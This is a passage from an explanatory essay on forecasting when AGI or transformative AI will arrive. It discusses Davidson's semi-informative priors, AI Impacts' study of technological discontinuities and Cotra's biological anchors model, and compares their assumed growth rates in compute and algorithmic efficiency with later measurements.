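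The forecast was also easy because Russell and Norvig had about 30 years of ratings and looked only two years ahead. If chess ratings behave like the logarithm of a cost, τ²/m is 4/30, or about 0.13, compared with 2 for the accumulated shocks, so error in the estimated trend hardly mattered. In a forecast that extends five years of AI data by ten years, τ²/m is 20 and the accumulated shocks are 10, so two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the trend.

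## Past inventions as a guide to when AI milestones arrive

Russell and Norvig could forecast the defeat of the world chess champion because chess programs have ratings to extrapolate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no such agreed scale. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, and estimated when someone will build it without measuring progress towards it. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College and founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much research and computing power has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

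### Why Laplace's rule fails

An obvious starting point is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown chance of happening. It treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, and assumes that before any evidence every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

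(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the ordinary frequency with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that he believed the Earth was 5,000 years old and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day. Many critics called this absurd, but the rule is meant for someone who knows only the record, and Laplace himself said that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will.

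AGI research failed to produce AGI in each of the 65 years from 1956 to 2020, and from that record Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036. But at the start of the Dartmouth project in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. People knew even then that ambitious research rarely succeeds so fast. Because the rule starts out far too optimistic, its forecast is still too optimistic after 65 failures.

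The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. Laplace's rule implies roughly the same guess, which is wrong because we know that most buildings last much longer.

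### The simplest version of the model

Davidson kept the repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes: what counts as a trial, when to start counting, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial and the count starts in 1956.

Suppose the forecaster begins with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures. The chance of success on the first trial, p, is then 1/(1 + b), so b = 1/p − 1. After n real failures, the next trial fails with probability (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the one after that with probability (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When we multiply k of these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + k) as the chance that all k trials fail. Therefore

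chance of success within the next k trials = k / (b + n + k)

Before any real trials, n is zero, so the chance of success reaches 50% after b trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore amounts to a guess, made in 1956, that AGI would take a median of 299 years. Specifying the median also solves the problem of units, because a forecaster who counts in months and keeps the same median makes b, n and k all twelve times larger and gets the same answer.

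Failures lower the estimate faster when there are fewer imaginary successes. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/110 with ten imaginary successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/1100 with a tenth of a success. Davidson found the extremes implausible and preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which give similar results for 2036.

Changing the start date also matters less than we might expect. People have always tried to automate their work, so Davidson tested a start in 5000 BC. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, this cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%, but it assumes that a Bronze Age year offered as good a chance of success as 2020. When he instead weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%.

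### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson used four reference classes to set it.

He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious research field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 past achievements of science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. On an optimistic reading, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, or a first-trial probability of about 1/50. On a conservative reading, meant to allow for the failures missing from the list, it had a 25% chance within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. He thought anything below 1/3000 was too pessimistic for a goal that a whole field was pursuing.

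The second class contains technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020, and it works as a check on the method. If the same reasoning applied to every such technology, it should not predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson assumed that ten of them would transform society and that fewer than half a breakthrough should be expected in a decade, which capped the first-trial probability at 1/100. Expecting fewer than a quarter of a breakthrough lowered the cap to 1/300. (The caps apply to the first year of effort. In the model, decades of failure would since have lowered the yearly chance.)

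He assumed that two technologies in all of history had transformed work and society, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its own chance should be lower, which gave a ceiling of 1/130. He acknowledged that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

The last class, mathematical conjectures, has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked up how long notable conjectures stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year.

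Davidson weighed these figures by judgment and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Only the conjectures have a measured yearly base rate. For the other classes, Davidson mostly put numbers on his own sense of what is plausible, which makes it easier to debate.

Here are the results for AGI by the end of 2036, as Davidson would have calculated them at the end of 2020 (n = 65, k = 16), and updated to the end of 2026 on the assumption that nobody builds AGI before then (n = 71, k = 10):

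| First-trial probability | Median wait from 1956 | From end of 2020 | From end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

(Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. That is roughly the model's output for 2036. Used as an input, it would produce a forecast of 15%.)

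The update lowers every estimate, because the model uses only years without success as evidence. Most of the decline comes from the shorter time left before 2036. If the chance of success in the first year is set at 1/300, six more years without success lower the chance for the following year only from 1/365 to 1/371.

By contrast, people who looked at AI itself came to expect AGI sooner over roughly the same period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, notes that the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for a less demanding definition of AGI. The two results are compatible because Davidson meant his figure as a prior, a starting point that people should adjust for everything it leaves out, which by 2026 was a great deal.

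### Counting research and compute

If each calendar year is one trial, a year with ten people working on AI counts as much as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years. This definition follows from a standard economic model of research if each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. When total research grows by a constant percentage each year, every year has the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

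To reuse the first-trial probability from the calendar version, he assumed that version suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He put AI's growth at 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a field growing at 4.3%. The 65 past years count as about 161 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With b still at 299, the formula gives 40/(299 + 161 + 40), or 8%, about twice the calendar estimate. Doubling the assumed 4.3% to 8.6% lowers the result to 5.1%.

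In Davidson's third version, each 1% rise in the record for compute used in a single training run counts as a new trial. To convert research into compute, he used data from image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, while total research had doubled about once. So he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and at 13% if it cost $100 billion. Adding estimates based on the brain's computing power raised his central figure for compute trials to 15%, mainly because those estimates start the count much later.

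The lower spending assumption already looks too cautious. Together with cheaper chips, it allowed for the largest training run to grow by a factor of about 2,000 between 2020 and 2036. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which would produce that much growth in about five years. In this version of the model, rapid growth adds failures to the record, but if it continues, it also adds chances of success before 2036.

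Davidson's overall estimate combined the three kinds of trial with some probability that AGI is impossible. He reduced the weight on any version that had expected AGI before 2020:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start, around 2000 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
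| Weight on research trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson set the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% shows how much the estimate varies under assumptions he found reasonable. He also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

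### Objections to the model

The calendar version of the model makes the first year of effort more likely to succeed than any later one, yet nobody could have built AGI in 1956. One can therefore question whether "the chance of success on the first trial" means anything. Davidson replied that the trials need not be literally true, because what matters is the distribution they imply for the total time or effort required. He also tested versions in which AGI has several independent parts, which makes early success very unlikely. When he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. These versions don't take into account how many parts remain unfinished, and someone who believed that many did would get a lower estimate.

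This reply makes the model coherent, but the answer still depends heavily on the original guess. Someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/1000 would lower it only to 1/1065 after 65 years of failure. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected at the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The lack of success so far can't justify that much pessimism, because it is mainly evidence against the view that AGI would be easy.

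A more serious objection to the sample of research goals is that all 11 were achieved. If we used the list without correction and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 75 years, the list's median, b would be 75 and the chance of AGI by 2036, starting from the end of 2020, would be about 10%. But suppose that for each goal on the list, researchers pursued another equally ambitious one and never reached it. Only a quarter of all the goals would then have been reached within 75 years, so b would be 225 and the chance would be about 5%. Davidson's conservative figure of 1/300 is a larger correction, but he had no count of failed goals to base it on.

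Such a count would require a list of goals that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome. Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have been well calibrated for them. He left this check for future work, so his method has not been tested the way Farmer and Lafond tested their cost forecasts.

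Sarma and colleagues value the framework mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may share the same errors, and less for its specific outputs. That is a good reason to consult the calendar version. The compute version is less independent, because Davidson took its price and spending projections from a draft of Cotra's report, the best-known of the detailed models. The RAND report also places the framework's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, but Davidson's own central estimate gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median date is after 2100.

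### How often progress jumps

Extrapolating a trend in AI performance would avoid the guess about 1956, but it gives the wrong date if progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology. The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then found measures with historical data, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the height of the tallest structure.

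They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of at least 100 years large. They called it robust if they judged that it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

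| Among 38 trends | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one jump of more than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least one large jump | 15 | 39% |
| At least one large and robust jump | 12 | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces all the large, robust jumps to ten events, including the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

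AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is not the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. The group calls its results a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, the share would be 8%, and the discussion there suggests that even this may be too high. The choice of cases could therefore change the base rate by a factor of four or more.

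Neither percentage refers to a fixed period, which a forecast needs. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance per decade. But some records go back thousands of years, and nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, while the other was the building of an Egyptian pyramid. The yearly rate for modern technology is therefore probably higher than the average, for the same reason that Davidson gave ancient years less weight.

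The size of a jump also depends on how the researchers drew the trend and what they measured. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of about 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

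Some jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had enough range. The first crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner's, so the record reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. Grace argues that people could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by watching the speed of rockets. AI could produce a similar jump on any measure that counts only complete jobs, if systems improve steadily at parts of a job before they can do all of it.

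The study found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, a neural network, won that contest by a wide margin in 2012, but the image result is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years of data. In a separate analysis, written before the study was complete, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a large jump on the way to AGI to be "quite low". It found the arguments that AGI is an exception unconvincing, but did not rule them out.

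## Brains and evolution as guides to the compute AI needs

Davidson's forecast for 2036 rose when he added estimates based on the brain's computing power. In those estimates, the brain serves as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Counting that computation would give researchers a starting value for what AI needs, but they would first have to decide what to count.

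### The brain in operations per second

Moravec published one of the best-known estimates of the brain's computing power in the late 1990s. He started from the retina, whose work resembles that of computer vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and he expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s.

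Moravec's estimate assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful computation as a gram of retina. It also covers only the computation a mature brain performs and leaves out the computation needed to train one. The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. By 2017, one Nvidia AI chip could perform about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, but nobody could make it do what a brain does.

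Joseph Carlsmith surveyed this and other methods in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The most direct method is to count events in the brain. Humans have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 2 times a second, or about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each crossing, the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Moravec's figure falls inside this range.

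Another method gives a physical upper limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

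### From a running brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. She used TAI to mean a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain and assumed the model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.

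For a neural network, the training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × Pᵅ is the number of examples a network of that size needs, which Cotra estimated from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

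To estimate the parameter count P, she noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She assumed the model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, in line with the speed of human speech and reactions. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

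The horizon length, H, was her largest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so H is about a second. Evolution got feedback on a human brain only after its owner had grown up and had children, so H was decades. But long tasks don't always need long horizons. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat humans with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

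Cotra found every value of H from one second to several years plausible. In one of her calculations, a model has to learn skills on timescales from one second to 32 years. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody had measured q, and the average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Because training compute is proportional to H, the second case requires about 150,000 times as much compute as the first.

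### The six anchors

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three and added three anchors that count something else. These are her median requirements, with the weights that Epoch AI gives in a summary written with her feedback:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15–20% |
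| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | The computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The three neural network anchors have a combined weight of 65%. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

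The lifetime anchor begins with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because AI systems learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She then raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP because companies could have afforded training runs at many of the lower values and had not produced a transformative model.

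For evolution, she multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each, which gives 10⁴¹. The last two figures describe nematodes, tiny worms with very simple nervous systems. There are so many of them that, by her estimate, they perform slightly more computation than all living humans do. (Later accounts sometimes give 10⁴⁵ for this anchor. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* attributes that number to Ege Erdil, who was estimating the cost of simulating the Earth's environment as well.)

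The genome anchor assumes that the model needs only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome, but a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Cotra was sceptical of it, partly because researchers would have to design a network with about a million times fewer parameters than usual for its computing power. She also calculated that, by the same reasoning, a model the size of a small part of a mouse's brain should have been able to learn new video games as quickly as a person after about $2.25 million of training. Nobody had built a model that could do this, despite various attempts.

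The lifetime anchor is right if our training methods are about as efficient as a child's learning, after the adjustment, and the evolution anchor is right if they are about as efficient as natural selection. At most one of these can be right, so Cotra mixed the six distributions instead of averaging the six point estimates. The middle of the mixture falls near the medium-horizon anchor.

### From a requirement to a date

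Cotra turned the requirement into a date by estimating when a developer could afford that much compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025, then more slowly, doubling every two years up to a ceiling tied to national income.

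If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5

GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would close that gap by 2049.

This shortcut ignores the faster growth before 2025 and the ceilings, but it comes close to Cotra's result. Her full calculation, which used the whole mixture of requirements, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra (2022) summarised her earlier view as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, and moved her median to 2040.

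### Expected and observed growth

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check directly how much compute it needs, but there are now enough data to check the growth rates. Alexander did this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared the inputs of Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more compute and that developers would build enormous data centres. He blames her forecast's late date mostly on her underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected it to cut compute needs by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI puts the factor at about 3.

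Accounts of the total error differ. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Others give 2.5 and 12 for what should be the same comparison. Both observed rates include a threefold gain from algorithms, and they differ only in whether physical compute grew 3.6-fold or fourfold.

The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the *observed* growth in physical compute, so he may have repeated it by mistake as the *expected* growth in effective compute. Alternatively, the expected 3.6 might include the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025. Her rates for later years multiply to about 2.5, as shown above, and the starting values in Davidson's model give roughly the same figure. For the long-run forecast, the best comparison is therefore 2.5 with 10.7 or 12.

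At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would rise from GPT-3's level to the medium-horizon anchor in about 11 years, by 2031, instead of 29 years. At 12-fold a year, it would get there only about six months sooner.

Algorithmic progress does not explain the whole difference. Cotra's long-run rates for spending and prices imply that physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, half the observed 3.6-fold. One reason is that developers lengthened their training runs, which she did not model. But she expected physical compute to grow faster before 2025 and then slow down, and it is not yet clear whether it will slow down.

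Cotra also used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, warned in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. The single values hid how much the growth rates matter, because readers saw thirteen orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the anchors and almost none about how quickly available compute would reach them.

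### A rate borrowed from image classifiers

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They re-implemented six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, and the 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Davidson also used the 44-fold figure. Cotra also cited a study in which software for a standard set of optimisation problems got twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years.

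She then lengthened the halving time to two or three years, arguing that researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also depend on progress in several areas, including vision and language. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main input, and that readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

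Hernandez and Brown's data imply a gain of a factor of about 1.7 a year, Cotra used about 1.3, and the later estimate is 3. On a log scale, about a third of the shortfall came from Cotra's adjustment and two-thirds from the rate she borrowed, so the forecast would have been much too slow even without the adjustment.

Image classifiers may have been a poor guide because of the task. Alexander notes that later research found rates of improvement differing by an order of magnitude between tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and left little room for improvement, while the hardest tasks still had plenty. Scale may also matter. Researchers writing for Epoch AI surveyed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a great deal of compute to develop and test, so a study of small models would miss much of their value.

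The six classifiers form a single trend on one task, so Cotra had close to one case. She argued plausibly that progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate general progress, but she had no other cases to test this against. Some critics suspect that a wish for a respectable-sounding date influenced such choices. She had little choice of data, since she knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, but she was free to choose the adjustment, and we can't tell from the result what motivated it.

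### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

Recent estimates for language models mostly fall between threefold and fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months equals a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) got about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested about 4.

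The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei called his number a guess, and he may have known the published estimates, so it is not a third independent measurement. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, whereas Cotra needed the cost of training them.

An estimate from late 2025 is far higher, at up to 60-fold a year. It concerns catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after the first model reaches it. That first model may have been inefficient, with its developer using a huge amount of compute to compensate, so later models can match it with much less.

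One objection was that a few such models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked more closely at versions of the analysis that each left out one model and conceded that his claim about this was wrong. He still expected the true rate of catch-up progress to be lower than the measured rate.

These rates imply very different waits for algorithms to cut compute needs by a factor of 1,000:

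| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Wait for a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3–1.4 | 2–3 years | 20–30 years |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months | 13 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 8 months | 7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 7.6 months | 6 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Catch-up progress, high estimate | 60 | 2 months | 1.7 years |

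A forecaster can't put the last figure directly into Cotra's model. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, it would have raised effective compute from GPT-3's level past the long-horizon anchor by about the middle of 2026. It's more likely that the units are mismatched than that the anchor is wrong. Catch-up progress measures how much less compute it takes to repeat an earlier result, while Cotra's model requires an estimate of how much more capable the same compute can make the best systems.

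### Do brains and AI use compute alike?

In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected using biology to estimate how much compute AI needs. He argued that brains and AI systems use compute so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A comparison with energy supports his argument. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but few people would use that figure to predict how much electricity the first human-level AI will use.

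He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a steady multiplier. In a passage quoted in *Bio Anchors*, he pointed out that Cotra's approach seems to imply that algorithms have become about fifty times more efficient since before deep learning. (Halving the compute required every 2.5 years gives that gain in 14 years.) If so, the older methods with fifty times as much compute should be able to reproduce anything deep learning could do in 2021, which he found absurd. Later evidence partly supports him. The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers depends heavily on scale, so no single multiplier between old and new algorithms applies at every scale.

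Cotra had anticipated part of this. She distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training run feasible, and she treated training one huge model as only one route to transformative AI. Epoch AI describes her question as giving a "soft upper bound", because a cleverer route might produce it sooner. She thought her model's probabilities were probably too high for the near future, when unforeseen obstacles could intervene, and too low for later decades, by which time researchers would have found other routes.

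This is a good defence of the anchors as a rough ceiling, because a search at least as efficient as evolution shouldn't need more computation than evolution used to find intelligence. But it doesn't justify a median. To say the requirement is as likely to be below 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP as above it, a forecaster needs to know how efficient our methods are compared with nature's.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists reasons why even the ceiling based on evolution may be too low. A developer repeating evolution might have to simulate the animals' environment too. We also observe only a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so it may usually take many more attempts than it did here. Erdil thought this selection effect could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude.

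Cotra's evidence for the relative efficiency of brains and machines was thin and came partly from comparing human technology with natural counterparts. *Open Thread 422* quotes a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that the comparisons included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip. Most of them have nothing to do with machine-learning algorithms, so they would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

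This is a serious problem, because Cotra's model treats the requirement as specific to 2020 and lowers it each year after that. If the comparisons can't distinguish 2020 from 2000 or 2040, the starting point of that decline is arbitrary. Twenty years of progress lowers the requirement by a factor of about 250 at her own rate, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion if progress is threefold a year.

### Did the anchors do any work?

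Alexander argues that the odd choices among the anchors hardly mattered. He says that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor he finds most plausible (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days). The midpoint between the lifetime and evolution anchors supports this, since on a logarithmic scale it is 34.5, the same as the medium-horizon anchor.

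Critics reply that this cancellation is a reason for suspicion. Averaging estimates or mixing distributions doesn't help if the method of generating the hypotheses no longer bears on the question. There is no reason for the errors in estimates based on worms and human childhoods to offset each other, so the midpoint could easily have been several orders of magnitude higher or lower. The cancellation also applies only to the median. The chance of transformative AI by 2031 came mainly from the low anchors, so removing them would have cut it sharply.

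Critics of Cotra's count point mainly to the nematodes. The count treats every worm in the ocean as part of the search that produced the human brain, although most of those worms had no bearing on how humans evolved. How much the count should include depends on where the search starts. A search that starts with apes and covers three million years, with 100,000 individuals alive at a time and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, takes about 10³⁴ FLOP, ten million times less than Cotra's 10⁴¹. Starting with apes assumes that a developer already has something as capable as an ape. Choosing between the two starting points requires a theory of which parts of evolution were hard.

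We can ask when effective compute would reach each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and ignoring Cotra's ceilings:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 2.5-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2037 |

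Only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far. In 2022, Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Cotra's count for the first 32 years of a human life, and PaLM was not transformative. That rules out the unadjusted figure. At the faster growth rate, effective compute passed the adjusted median of 10²⁸ in about 2025, also without transformative AI. This is only slight evidence against the anchor, because half of its distribution lies above the median, and it isn't evidence against the whole forecast, because Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

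Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because METR's measurements show that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes, and are approaching tasks that take a day. But METR's time horizon describes a finished model, while Cotra's describes its training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours is evidence that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks. This would make the anchor more plausible, since Cotra had named such carryover as one way a short horizon might be enough.

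Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. That recalculation used new growth rates and also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The new growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios: aggressive (2026), central (2027–28) and conservative (2035).

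The lower requirement came from two estimates about AI rather than from biology: that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Observing current systems is probably a better guide than estimating past worm populations, but 2.5% is still a rough guess. So it is too early to conclude that the anchors were about right and only the growth rate was wrong.

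### What nobody can score yet

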